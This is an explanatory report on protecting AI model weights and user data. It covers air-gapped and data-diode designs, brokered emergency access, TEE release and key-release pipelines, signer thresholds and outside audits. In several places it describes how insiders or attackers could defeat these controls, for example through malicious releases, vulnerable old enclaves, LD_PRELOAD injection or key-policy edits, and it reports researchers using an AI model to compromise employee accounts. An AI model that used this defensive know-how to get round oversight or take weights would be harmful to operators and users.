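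A data diode lets data through in only one direction, which makes ordinary networking awkward. When a computer sends a file over the internet, the other machine normally confirms each part, and the sender repeats whatever went missing. Nothing can come back through a diode, so the sender has to add extra data from which the receiver can rebuild lost parts, and it gets no confirmation that the file arrived. Diodes don't require exotic equipment, though. *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (2026) covers building them from ordinary parts, and cites lidi, free software for the purpose from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI.

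*Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (RAND, 2026) describes a data centre for inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests, not training one. The facility is meant to protect the weights, the algorithms and the data that users send. Diodes are central to the design. They sit between strictly separated partitions, so that breaking into one gives an intruder as little help as possible with the next.

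An inference service has to receive requests and return answers, so data must flow both ways. One data diode can carry requests in and another can carry answers out, but an attacker might still send a malformed request that exploits a flaw and receive stolen data among the answers. Diodes reduce the number of places where this can happen, and the programs at those places have to be extremely reliable.

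RAND proposes formally verifying the protocols that carry data between partitions. This means proving mathematically that a program follows its specification for every possible input, whereas testing checks only a sample. Such proofs are laborious and become much harder as a program grows, which is one reason to leave out every feature the centre doesn't need. They can't correct a badly written specification, and they don't show whether the model's answers are safe.

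The software in the centre is fixed and few people can enter, which rules out most ordinary ways of dealing with a fault. An engineer couldn't send a quick correction from her desk, as she still can in a no-login service. To fix a software bug, the operator would presumably have to build and verify a new version elsewhere and have authorised staff carry it in. Replacing a broken accelerator would require a new one that had passed the site's checks and someone with permission to fit it. A site with enough spare machines could leave the broken one switched off until the next scheduled visit.

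### Leaving things out

A related design exercise gives a reason to accept such inconvenience. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a set of slides from March 2026 by Comer, who works at RAND, and Young, describes how they set out to protect an AI data centre from a state. They used STPA, a safety engineering method that starts from the losses an organisation can't accept and works back to the rules that would prevent them. The participants listed the steps a data centre has to perform, removed every step and feature they could, defined how the remaining parts must behave, and then repeated the process.

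The table lists the five choices they made, with what each would probably mean for an operator.

| Subject | Choice | Practical effect |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Intermittent, for work that can tolerate delay | Users may have to wait for an answer |
| Software and connections | Fixed software, no networking | No quick patches or remote support |
| Design | Custom-built for one purpose | Fewer standard products and suppliers |
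| Materials | Restricted physical inputs | Spare parts and drives need inspection |
| People | As few as possible on site | Fewer insiders, but fewer hands for repairs |

Comer and Young conclude that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside". Thiergart and colleagues take an approach closer to that. They wrote their draft as a supplement to a large NIST catalogue of security controls, partly because many organisations already use it, and they try to leave researchers room to experiment. The disagreement arises partly because the two designs have different purposes, and a centre used only to answer questions can do without most of what a research laboratory needs.

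Another option is to isolate a smaller part of the system. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 contributors from industry, government and research ranked a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth among the most important projects in AI security. If such a module worked, an intruder who controlled the rest of the server still couldn't copy the model, and operators might not have to seal off everything around it. The report discloses that several of its authors work for a company that sells AI security services.

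### Attacks that cross an air gap

Disconnected systems still need software, data, spare parts and people, and an attacker can use any of these to get in. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant and was discovered in 2010, probably crossed an air gap on a USB drive. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists digital access to air-gapped networks among the ways to attack AI companies, along with exploiting the signals that equipment leaks.

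Hardware can also arrive with a hidden weakness. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* recommends that the US Department of Commerce map the supply chains of AI data centres and discourage operators from buying components from China. The SL5 draft calls for companies to inspect critical parts and test a sample of accelerators before accepting them. Isolating a site may make it hard for an implant added at the factory to send anything out, but the implant could still sabotage the machines.

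Training data is harder to inspect than a circuit board. Thiergart and colleagues require all outside data to be held in a separate staging area until it has passed screening for hidden attacks on the model. They admit that the best available screening is inadequate against a sophisticated attacker. An air gap doesn't stop these attacks, because the company's own staff bring the data in.

These attacks take more effort than using a stolen password, and many of them need someone near the site or inside a supplier. An intruder who gets in also has trouble receiving instructions and sending results back. The strongest argument for an air gap is that it forces even a capable state into slower and riskier operations. This benefit depends on the operator enforcing the rules every day, because one forgotten maintenance connection would undo much of it.

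### Costs and recommended uses

The largest drawback that the SL5 draft concedes is its effect on training. Companies increasingly want to train one model across several data centres, which must regularly exchange updates to the model. Under the draft, any update too large for the cap has to travel on physical media. Over a connection of one megabit per second, a two-terabyte update would take the same 185 days as the stolen weights. Thiergart and colleagues say that distributed training "may prove infeasible". One speculative alternative is to carry drives between sites once a day for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. A company that can't make this work would have to fit each training run into one facility.

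Companies also can't add most of the protections at short notice. Chip makers need to design security features into their products years ahead, and shielded buildings take a long time to plan and construct. The authors doubt that private employers can vet staff thoroughly enough without government help. They also haven't settled how to keep the links between sites working when an encryption device fails, since a failed device is supposed to block all traffic rather than let any through unprotected.

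RAND is more confident about its inference centre, which it says operators could build today with proven technology. But its recommended next steps are detailed design and prototypes, so the claim is more about the components than a working facility. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and concedes that the fixed software and limited connections make it unsuitable for many other purposes. Emergency response is a surprising choice because intermittent service was acceptable in the March exercise, whereas an emergency team would need a reliably available centre or a second system for urgent requests.

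Other supporters of air gaps care more about their own data than about a developer's weights. *Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026) argues for air-gapped systems over cloud models on grounds of privacy, security and control of data. This approach suits an organisation that can run a model on its own premises for its own staff. General guidance is more cautious about air gaps. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* quotes NIST's draft, which says that data centres must "sometimes" use physical air gaps, alongside encryption and strict access control.

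A public service such as Apple's cannot use the SL5 Network, because users have to reach the model over the internet. Apple could in principle disconnect only the management side, leaving users' requests as the only way in. Its engineers would then have to visit the data centres to install every release, and an attacker could still look for flaws in the software that reads the requests.

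## The case for keeping emergency access

An operator that removes remote logins has to decide in advance which fixed set of commands its engineers will need. If the set includes draining and restarting a node, engineers can deal with any fault that a restart cures, but an unforeseen fault may need a command that isn't in the set. Supporters of emergency access argue that keeping it for such cases does less harm than an outage nobody can end, provided that engineers seldom use it, need approval each time and leave a record.

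Google's history supports the first part of this argument. In Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering*, Benjamin Treynor Sloss, who created the teams that keep its services running, recalls that they met "new classes of outages" as Google grew to over 1,000 times its earlier computing power. Google engineers write in an article for USENIX, a computing association, that they now focus less on single broken components and more on how the parts of a system interact. One of their methods is STPA, which Comer and Young used to decide what to leave out of a data centre. Unforeseen failures can therefore be a reason to simplify a system as well as to keep emergency access to it. The case for emergency access is stronger for large services that change every week, because their operators can't simplify them as much.

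### How an engineer gets in

Brokered access is the usual way to control emergency access. Engineers have no standing rights on any node and must obtain them for each job from an intermediary, the broker. Suppose 40 nodes have stopped responding after a software release, and restarting them hasn't helped. The engineer on call wants to read the operating system's error log on one of them. The details are invented, but the steps combine Google's practice with a general design from Open Security Architecture, a community site.

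The engineer first files a request that names the node, the command she wants to run and the time she needs. She gives a reason and includes the incident number so that somebody can check that the incident exists. The broker confirms that she is on call and passes the request to a second engineer who knows the service. He reads both the command and her description of it. She has asked for an hour, but reading a log takes minutes, so he approves 15 minutes.

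The broker then issues a credential that works only on that node and expires after 15 minutes. The credential can stay in an encrypted vault and never reach her laptop, so a thief has less to copy.

An engineer's command goes to a proxy, a server between her and the node, which checks it against a list of permitted commands, runs it if it is allowed and returns the output. The proxy blocks any attempt to copy the memory of the program that runs the model. It also limits how fast she can send commands, so a faulty script can't reach the whole fleet at once. It records who ran each command, when and why, and some proxies also record her keystrokes and a video of her screen. Her credential expires after 15 minutes, even if she forgets to log out. Later, someone who took no part in the repair compares the record with her request for access.

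Emergency access relaxes some of these limits because the proxy's list of permitted commands may lack the one an engineer needs. In Open Security Architecture's design, an emergency session skips the normal approval process, but two people must still authorise it, and it is fully recorded and expires automatically. If the engineer gets a root shell, the proxy can do little to restrict her, and safety depends mostly on the second person and the record.

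### Zero Touch Production

Under Google's Zero Touch Production, every change to the systems that serve users must come from automation, pass a software check beforehand, or go through an audited break-glass mechanism. Czapiński and Wolafka, two of the company's reliability engineers, describe this rule in their talk *Zero Touch Prod* (2019).

They were worried about accidents as much as attacks. An engineer who means to shut down an idle cluster of servers may mistype its name and shut down a busy one. Another may write a quick script to reboot a few machines and delete old data, and a misplaced wildcard sends it to all of them. The danger grows with the number of people who have access. Czapiński and Wolafka assume 14 engineers for each service, and a 0.1% chance that any one of them makes a mistake that causes a major outage. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one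 such outage is:

- one service, 14 engineers: 1 − 0.999^14 = 1.4%
- 100 services, 1,400 engineers: 1 − 0.999^1,400 = 75%

Google gives each automated system only the rights its job requires. A separate safety service can block attempts to stop a program that still has users, or freeze all changes during an outage. Google also checks that the software on its machines comes from reviewed source code. Czapiński and Wolafka point out that an engineer acting alone could still switch a service off or restore an old version with a known security flaw. Such commands go through a proxy that holds them until a colleague approves.

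The approval system can fail too, perhaps in the same outage the engineer is trying to fix. Google has a fallback for each part of the system.

| What has failed | What the engineer can do |
|---|---|
| The approval service | Call the team that runs it, or ask to act alone and give a reason, which should alert security staff |
| Something the proxy depends on | Call the team responsible, or have the proxy switched to an emergency mode that, for example, stores its logs locally |
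| The proxy itself | Ask for temporary membership of the group with direct access |

The last fallback restores the direct access that the proxies replaced. An intruder with one engineer's credentials might therefore disable the approval service, claim an emergency and ask to act alone. The alert to security staff would then be the main defence, and they would have to respond within minutes, while everyone was already busy with the outage.

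Czapiński and Wolafka also tried to estimate the benefit of the whole approach. Google set criteria for which outages to count, studied a sample of postmortems (the reports engineers write after an outage), and extrapolated to the rest. It estimated that the approach could have prevented about 13% of the outages in scope or made them less severe, and that the savings were significantly higher than the cost of adopting the system. These are Google's own figures from 2019, and the talk describes the sample only as "statistically relevant", without giving its size or the criteria.

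The 13% figure is also easy to misread. It measures the benefit of removing people's routine access, not how often an emergency login ended an outage. Someone who wants to remove emergency access too could cite the same figure.

### RAND's Security Level 3

Google built its tools over years, whereas RAND's Security Level 3 (SL3) is for AI companies that want better protection within months. Companies can introduce its 262 controls step by step. RAND adapted the controls from the same NIST catalogue as the SL5 draft, and they address 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND's 2024 study identified 38 vectors across all kinds of attacker, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND study.

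The NIST catalogue allows remote administration under conditions. SPARTA's *AC-17(4)* reproduces the control for privileged commands, which need more than an ordinary user's rights. An organisation may authorise their remote use only for needs it has defined and in a form that leaves assessable evidence. It must also document why it needs remote access. RAND's summary of SL3 doesn't list individual controls, so it is unclear whether SL3 adopts this wording or something stricter.

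A company that followed the NIST control would end up with something close to brokered access, but it would write the list of permitted needs itself, and an entry such as "troubleshooting" could cover almost anything. The timetable also makes brokered access the likelier choice for a company aiming at SL3, because it can put a broker in front of its existing servers in a few months, whereas copying Apple's design would mean rebuilding the software on every node.

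SPARTA collects security guidance for spacecraft, and its notes on the control recommend independent approval and detailed logs while "still allowing essential recovery actions". Satellite operators need that exception more than most because nobody can reach the hardware to reset it. An AI data centre usually has staff on site, so to justify the same exception its operator has to show that reaching the rack would take too long or that the repair needs someone who is off site.

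### What AI developers say they do

Anthropic introduced a form of brokered access to weights in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) uses its own numbering, so its level 3 is not the same as RAND's. Employees who need access to weights must identify themselves with a physical security key, give a justification, and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. A thief who takes over one account therefore still needs a colleague's approval. The permission expires automatically.

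Anthropic's 2025 standard covers "basic" insiders, who lack access to systems that process weights. It explicitly excludes "sophisticated" insiders, whom Anthropic defines as people who have standing access to those systems or can request temporary access. The engineers most likely to open an emergency session are in the second group. The approval step may still stop a dishonest engineer, but Anthropic didn't claim that it would. The company also planned to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls, so some existed at the time.

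By 2026 Anthropic was reducing standing access, meaning access that needs no request. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide effort that began in April, for which about 150 product engineers temporarily moved to security, reliability and privacy. Fewer people and automated accounts now have standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data, and the computing clusters block outgoing traffic by default. Anthropic doesn't say how many accounts had standing access before or how many have it now. Automated accounts need separate treatment because a program can't press a physical security key.

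Updates to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* show the company becoming more willing to consider isolation. In May 2026 it was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. On 19 October it reported that it had built prototypes and planned to run inference in isolated environments "in the near future". It had mainly tested how much productivity its staff would lose, and had done less work on physical security. Anthropic also wants to have central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027, and to use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people and other AI systems. Such a system could check every emergency session in full, which busy human reviewers might not manage.

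Some of the information about OpenAI comes from its critics. Five people familiar with the company told Reuters, in a report carried by The Indian Express, that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the details of many unrelated projects, because most of the code was in one repository. OpenAI replied that the repository doesn't contain model weights, that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that it now regularly reviews the security of its internal tools. One of Reuters' sources said that in August a senior executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security infrastructure. OpenAI's replies concern source code and tools, and give little information about who can log in to the servers that run the models.

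The same report describes how outsiders can gain employees' access. The security company Hacktron AI said that in July three of its researchers used an Anthropic model to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees, and from there reached some of OpenAI's internal systems, including the shared repository. The researchers told OpenAI, which took steps against similar attacks. The attack didn't involve an emergency path, but an attacker who can impersonate one engineer can at least request an emergency session, and one who can impersonate several may be able to approve it.

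### Microsoft's digital escorts

An approver can be genuine and still not understand what he is approving. Microsoft ran a large system with this weakness for nearly a decade. The US Defense Department requires anyone who handles its sensitive data to be a US citizen, national or permanent resident, but many of the engineers who maintain Microsoft's cloud work abroad, some in China. So from about 2016 Microsoft used "digital escorts", US citizens with security clearances who entered commands on the engineers' behalf. The news organisation ProPublica revealed the arrangement in July 2025.

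An engineer in China would open a support ticket, and an escort in the United States would pick it up. On a video call, the engineer briefly described the job, such as changing a firewall or installing an update, then sent the commands, which the escort pasted into the government's system. One contractor, Insight Global, had about 50 escorts, who handled hundreds of these exchanges a month.

Many escorts couldn't judge what they were pasting. An Insight Global job advertisement from January 2025 offered from $18 an hour and made a security clearance the main requirement, with technical skills only "highly preferred". One escort told ProPublica, "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell." Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said an escort would have no idea if a script with a harmless name did something malicious.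 NIST's guidelines for maintenance staff without clearances already called for escorts who are "technically qualified".

Microsoft answered that the engineers had no direct access to customers' data or systems and that escorts received specific training. It also had a US employee check requests through an internal review called Lockbox, and it used automated code reviews. Insight Global said it assessed candidates' technical abilities. ProPublica didn't establish that anyone had used an escort to attack the government, and Erickson thought an engineer could disrupt only a limited range of systems.

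Outside reviewers had little chance to spot the problem. A security plan that Microsoft submitted to the Defense Department, which ProPublica later obtained, did not mention the company's operations in China or its foreign engineers. Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for the department's cloud that July. Nextgov's *Pentagon bans tech vendors from using China-based personnel following a ProPublica investigation* (2025) reported in September that the ban now covered other vendors. Microsoft had used a similar arrangement in GCC, a cloud service for other parts of the government, and declined to tell ProPublica whether it would keep using escorts.

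On paper, the escort system was well supervised. Every session had two people, one of them with a clearance, and logs recorded what happened. The case is good evidence that the number of approvers doesn't measure safety. It is weaker evidence against emergency access itself, because escorts were used for everyday maintenance and would paste in whatever commands the engineers sent.

Erickson described the benefit of an escort as "a recording and a witness". Its value depends on what the escorted engineer can reach. A recording helps his colleagues find and repair the damage if he sabotages a server. If he copies the weights, the company can identify him from the recording but can't get the weights back.

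### Designing the path in advance

Supporters of emergency access reply that emergencies will still happen without it. If a service is down and no available command fixes it, engineers will look for another way in, perhaps by rushing out a release that contains a shell, with little time for review. A company that designs emergency access beforehand can at least test it and decide who may use it.

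The approver has to be someone who could have done the repair. This costs money, which is partly why Microsoft chose escorts. Indy Crowley, the manager who proposed them, told ProPublica that hiring US citizens to maintain the government's cloud directly would have made it prohibitively expensive. Finding a qualified approver is less of a problem for Google's teams, since in Czapiński and Wolafka's example two engineers are on call for each service at any time. A small company may have only one person awake who understands the fault, and would have to wake another or accept a longer outage.

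The session should also give the engineer access to as little as possible. An operator could drain the faulty node, erase the users' data and withdraw the key to the model before the engineer logs in. Before returning to service, the node would restart from an approved release and pass attestation again. This would make some faults harder to diagnose, because they appear only while the model is running.

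As the engineer types, the node should send records of her session to a system that she can't change. Google's fallback of storing logs locally is weaker if she can also get root on the machine that holds them. Emergency access also has to work when the broker is down, preferably without letting anyone act alone. For example, two people could each hold half of a credential.

Google also suggests counting how often engineers use emergency procedures when there is no emergency. A rising count is a sign that the ordinary tools lack a command people need. If the operator adds a checked version of that command, engineers have one less reason to use the emergency procedures, and unusual requests become easier to notice.

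Whether an operator should keep even a carefully designed emergency access path depends mainly on what the path can reach. Suppose, to use invented figures, that an operator needs emergency access once in four years, and that going without it would add $20 million to the cost of that outage, or $5 million a year on average. If the path adds a one-in-1,000 chance each year that someone steals weights worth $10 billion, its expected cost is $10 million a year and the operator should remove it. If nodes discard the model's key before anyone logs in, and this reduces the chance to one in 10,000, the expected cost falls to $1 million a year and the path is worth keeping. An operator can estimate the cost of an outage from past ones, but has much less evidence for estimating the chance of theft.

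## Do software updates bring the access back?

A company that closes every login must still update its software to fix bugs, patch security flaws and support new models. Anyone who can install new software on a node can also install a way in. Critics therefore argue that no-login designs only move power from the engineers who used to log in to the people who build, sign and approve releases. Defenders reply that a release is harder to misuse than a login because it takes longer, colleagues can review it, and it goes to the whole fleet, while someone with a login can quietly single out one target.

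Both sides can find support in NVIDIA's reference architecture, a published design for running one company's model on another company's servers. The model runs in a virtual machine inside a TEE. According to NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle*, the developer disables SSH and interactive login, and limits the machine's image (the file it starts from) to what it needs to run the model. The weights stay encrypted until the machine passes attestation. If the image changes, the machine gets no production keys until someone has approved the new measurement.

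NVIDIA splits the work among several parties. The developer decides which measurements to approve. The company that owns the servers starts the virtual machines but never holds the keys. A key-release authority checks the attestations and gives out the keys, and by default it has no administrative rights on the servers. However, NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* acknowledges that a malicious image from the developer or a compromised attestation or key-release administrator can defeat this arrangement. So the critics are right that a release can restore access. How much this matters depends on how many people an attacker would have to recruit or deceive.

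### From source code to signature

Suppose the program that runs the model crashes on very long prompts, and an engineer writes a 200-line fix. If the engineer is dishonest, he might add a few lines that copy users' prompts to an outside server. An attacker who has infected an honest engineer's laptop could add the same lines.

Reviewers are supposed to catch an update that restores access. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a paper on running models inside TEEs, recommends opening the source code to the model's owner, the company that runs the servers and, if possible, the users. It also recommends keeping the program generic, so that it can load many models and seldom has to change. Reviewers then have fewer releases to read, but they can still miss a well-hidden flaw. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), a design for protecting the servers that pass prompts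 on to AI models, also relies on users auditing a small program. It acknowledges that an audit makes an attack by a malicious author harder but not impossible.

For developers who won't show their code to anyone, *Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes running automated checks on the code inside a TEE, which signs the results. The customer learns what the checks found without seeing the code. The prototype used a tool that scans Python programs for security problems. Such a tool can find careless mistakes, but a dishonest developer can run it beforehand and adjust the code until it passes.

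A build server then turns the reviewed code into an image. Anyone who controls that server can add code that no reviewer saw, which is why Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider it an attractive target. The main defence is a reproducible build, which gives the same output every time. The model's owner, the server company and perhaps a customer each build the image separately and compare the results. If they all get the same measurement, beginning with 7c20, none of them has added anything on its own.

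Few TEE projects have builds that outsiders can reproduce. *They don't care about this* (Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2026) examined 115 deployments of TEE software. In 88 of them, the developers hadn't published the source code, something to compare a build with, or either. The researchers reproduced ten of the other 27, three of them only with information that the developers gave them privately. Tools that fix the exact version of every component may help. Outside academia, three of the seven projects that used them were reproducible, compared with three of the 57 with no identifiable build system. An AI company can avoid some of the obstacles by having two of its own teams build each release, but that only reassures people who trust the company.

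Next, someone signs the image, and the nodes reject any image without a valid signature. A thief who copies the signing key can sign any image. *A practical approach for updating an integrity-enforced operating system* (2021) discusses The Update Framework, a design for software updates that makes this harder by giving different keys to different roles. Even a genuine signature proves only that a key holder approved the image, possibly without knowing what was in it.

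### From approval to readable weights

The release now has a valid signature, but the key service still accepts only the old measurement, 3fa8, so an administrator has to add the new one, 7c20, to its list. The administrator could instead add the measurement of an unreviewed image, so a second person should check that the value matches the independent builds. Similarly, the key service in *Dstack* (2025) gives secrets only to versions of the code that enough people have signed for in a shared registry. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) suggests that both parties to a service could approve each new version separately, but leaves this to future work.

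This step also limits what engineers can do in a rush. If the service is down and they send out a release that contains a shell, a node may start it, but the key service will not release the model's key because the measurement is new. The engineers would then have a shell on a node without readable weights. NVIDIA applies this rule to emergency changes too, so a change that alters a measured component stops key release until someone has reviewed, approved and registered the new measurement.

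After the approval, the operator drains each node and restarts it from the new image. An administrator of the host could start the old image instead. If the old version has a known security flaw, an attacker can exploit it inside a TEE that still passes attestation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn of this attack, known as "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave", and advise operators to withdraw an old version's access to keys when they retire it. Yet NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* advises operators to keep the values needed to return to an earlier version. An operator can do both by storing the old values but taking them off the active list. Returning to the old version would then require a new approval, which could lengthen an outage.

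When the new image starts, the processor signs a measurement of it, which the key service checks. An administrator of the service could weaken that check, for example by accepting machines in debug mode, whose memory an attacker can inspect. NVIDIA therefore wants operators to test the service after every change to it, including with requests it should refuse. The examples in NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* include an altered image, a GPU with confidential computing switched off, and an attempt to run a command inside the container through Kubernetes, all of which must fail.

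If the check succeeds, the service sends the model's key in a form that only this virtual machine can read. In the procedure Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the machine creates a temporary pair of keys and includes the public one in its attestation. The service encrypts the model's key with the public key. Only the private key, which stays inside the TEE, can decrypt the result, so someone who intercepts the message can't read the model's key.

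The weak point is the policy that determines who gets the key. Anyone who can edit it can in effect decrypt the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an attacker who takes over a model owner's AWS administrator account. He finds the encrypted weights in storage, gives himself permission to use the key and decrypts them. Because he never touches the source code, the build server or a node, he avoids every check on the release.

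To prevent this, the model's owner can run the key service on its own machine, outside the cloud company's control, or inside the TEE. Both options are difficult to build. The owner can also keep the service offline except when a node needs to load the model, but a large fleet might need it too often for this to help much. NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* requires a record of each key released or refused, including the version of the policy in force. An investigator could use the record to find an unauthorised change, but only after the thief had the weights.

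Once it has the key, the approved program decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts answering users. Any remaining hidden code can now read the weights and prompts, but it still has to get them out. NVIDIA FLARE's *IP Protection Security Architecture with FLARE and Confidential Computing*, a design for training and running models on other organisations' machines, blocks all incoming and outgoing network ports except those on an approved list. The code might still send data through an open port or hide it in the model's answers, which the service has to let through.

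### Settings and firmware

An attacker may not need a new release if he can change how an approved one behaves. WhatsApp has a service that summarises users' messages inside TEEs, which Trail of Bits audited for Meta before the launch. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) explains that the system loaded some of its settings after the processor had taken the measurement. An insider at Meta could have used one of them, LD_PRELOAD, to make Linux load his own library into the program. Attestation would still have succeeded while the library copied every message. Meta now blocks that setting and restricts what the others can contain.

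The measurement also left out the tables that describe a machine's hardware to its operating system. A malicious hypervisor could have used them to present a fake device with access to protected memory. Meta added a check of the tables' signatures at start-up. The auditors found 28 issues, eight of them severe. Meta fixed or partly fixed 20 before the launch and left only minor ones open. Trail of Bits expects other services to make the same mistakes, though one audit isn't enough to tell how common they are.

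NVIDIA FLARE deliberately keeps some settings on a part of the disk that the host's owner can change before start-up, because each participating organisation has its own privacy and login policies. An operator that allows this has to make sure that none of those settings can expose data. Including every sensitive setting in the measurement would be safer, but changing one would then require the same approval as a new release.

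Firmware is harder to review because it usually comes from the hardware's manufacturer without source code, so the operator has to trust the manufacturer's review and signing process. Genuine but outdated firmware is also dangerous, since its flaws may be public. WhatsApp's software originally relied on the version number that a processor's firmware reported, so compromised firmware could have falsely reported a current version number. The software now takes the number from a certificate signed by AMD, the processor's maker. For GPUs, Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes writing the permitted firmware versions into the checking program.

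NVIDIA treats firmware much like other software. Operators have to validate a new version and update the approved values before the nodes can get production keys again. This delay gives reviewers time to catch a bad update, but it also gives attackers more time to exploit flaws that a good update would fix.

### How many people should sign?

If a release needs several signatures, an attacker has to compromise more people, but an absent signer can also block an honest release. Suppose, to use invented figures, that each signer has a 5% chance of being compromised and a 10% chance of being unavailable when a release is ready. If the signers are independent of each other, the chances for two signers who must both approve are:

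- both compromised: 0.05^2 = 0.25%
- at least one unavailable: 1 − 0.9^2 = 19%

If any two of five signers can approve, the chances are:

- at least two compromised: 1 − 0.95^5 − 5 × 0.05 × 0.95^4 = 2.3%
- fewer than two available: 0.1^5 + 5 × 0.9 × 0.1^4 = 0.05%

| Signatures needed | Attacker can approve a bad release | Absences block a good release |
|---|---|---|
| One of one | 5% | 10% |
| Two of two | 0.25% | 19% |
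| Two of five | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| Three of five | 0.12% | 0.9% |

With two of two signers required, nearly one release in five has to wait, and the company would soon be tempted to bypass the rule. Requiring two of five almost never causes a delay, but the attacker can choose among ten pairs of signers, so the risk is about nine times as high as with two of two. Requiring three of five causes fewer delays and carries less risk than two of two, provided the company can find five people who can judge a release.

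### What the signers share

The calculation is wrong if one event can compromise several signers together. Suppose all five use the same program to inspect releases, and there is a further 1% chance that an attacker has altered it to hide his code. The risk when three of the five must sign then rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%. Adding more signers who use the same program can't bring the risk below 1%.

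Reproducible builds can fail in the same way. If every party uses a compiler that an attacker has infected, they will all produce the same infected image and their measurements will match. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 conference talk about build tools for TEE software that were downloaded over an unencrypted connection, where an attacker on the network could have altered them. People also tend to use identical tools because their output has to be identical. Wilde and colleagues couldn't match the official release of Gramine, which runs ordinary programs inside TEEs, until they copied its developers' operating system, components and compiler settings.

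Signers may also share suppliers and managers. One setup in NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* uses Fortanix products for both attestation and key release, so a break-in at Fortanix might defeat both checks. Five signers with the same manager may all sign when she says a release is urgent, and five in the same country can all receive the same court order. A signer who can't understand the code adds little protection, as with Microsoft's escorts. To bring the risk near the calculated figure, a company would need competent signers who work in different organisations and use different tools.

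### When a release is safer than a login

An engineer with a root login can pick one user and copy that person's prompts within minutes. To do the same through a release, she has to get her code past a reviewer and the signers, then wait for the nodes to restart. The signed image also remains as evidence that investigators can examine later, whereas a login leaves them only what the system recorded about her session.

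But a release doesn't have to go to the whole fleet. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) warned that governments or criminals might coerce or bribe software companies into sending compromised updates to particular users. *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017) calls this a targeted backdoor and notes that signatures don't prevent it if the attacker can sign. An AI operator could target one person by putting a special release on one node and sending that person's requests there. A staged rollout would provide an innocent reason for that node to differ from the others.

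Meta tries to prevent this in its WhatsApp service. As in Apple's system, an outside relay hides the user's network address, so Meta can't route a particular person to a particular machine. The user's phone also checks the node's measurement against a public log kept by a third party. Any secret release would be missing from that log. An attacker could still send the whole fleet a program that copies only the prompts containing a certain name, but that rule would have to be in the release, where a careful reviewer might find it.

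The defenders' reply is much weaker for model weights, because a thief may need only one node and doesn't care how many others receive the release. Finding the malicious code a week later is too late to prevent the theft. An operator therefore has to stop a bad release before it receives the model's key, or limit how much data can leave the node, as the SL5 draft does.

The reply is strongest for users' data in a service where nobody can approve their own release, outsiders can see every approved measurement, and changing the settings or the key policy requires as many approvals as releasing new software. It fails if one administrator can edit the key policy alone. If that administrator can also reach the encrypted weights, they can read the model as easily as an engineer with a root login.

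A test could settle much of this dispute for a particular service. The operator would give the testers one engineer's account, then control of the build server, then a key-release administrator's account. At each stage, the testers would try to get the production key released to an unreviewed program, and the operator would record how long they took and who noticed. Running the same test on a service with brokered logins would show which service is easier to abuse. Operators could also publish how often they change the key policy outside the normal process. If they made such changes every month, the critics would have a strong case.

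## Can outsiders check that the access is gone?

An operator can test its own release process and withhold a bad result, so a hospital that sends patients' notes to the service will want evidence from someone else. One working login proves that remote access exists, but to show that none exists, a checker has to rule out every route on every node, from SSH to the baseboard management controller (BMC). The checker also has to show that access will remain impossible after the check ends.

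Sampling doesn't help much. Imagine a fleet of 10,000 nodes in which ten have a secret login. If an inspector examines 100 nodes at random, the chance of finding at least one of the ten is:

- 1 − 0.99^10 = 9.6%

To raise that to 95%, the inspector would have to examine about 2,600 nodes, and a dishonest operator could still add the login a week later.

Operators have offered outsiders three kinds of evidence. Several have hired a security company to review the system and publish a report. Apple publishes the software and enters each release in a transparency log, a public record that nobody can alter unnoticed. Attestation lets a client check the node at each connection.

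### AWS's two design reviews

In the last quarter of 2022, AWS hired NCC Group, a British security company, to review its Nitro System. Liguori reports in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* that NCC examined seven claims. Five restate AWS's promises about logins, encrypted disks and administrative commands. The other two are that employees can't read encrypted network traffic, and that hosts run only tested and signed software, which employees can't install directly.

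Redford (2023), in *Public Report*, announced NCC's work as an architecture review of the Nitro design. Liguori, a senior engineer at AWS, quotes NCC's finding of no gaps "as a matter of design". Neither mentions anyone reading source code or trying to break into a live host. The review therefore supports the claim that AWS planned a system without logins, but gives much less support to the claim that every host matches the plan. Someone studying the design might notice a support command that copies memory, but wouldn't find a debugging account that an engineer forgot to delete. The review is also nearly four years old, and AWS has presumably changed much of the software since.

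NCC later reviewed EKS, AWS's managed version of the Kubernetes orchestrator, and AWS published the result in 2025. AWS's *Amazon Elastic Kubernetes Service gets independent affirmation of its zero operator access* lists eight claims about the control plane, the machines that run the orchestrator itself:

- AWS staff can't open an interactive session on a control-plane machine.
- They can't read, copy or change customer content there.
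- Their administrative commands can't reach customer content on the nodes that run customers' programs.
- Several people must review and approve any change to those commands.
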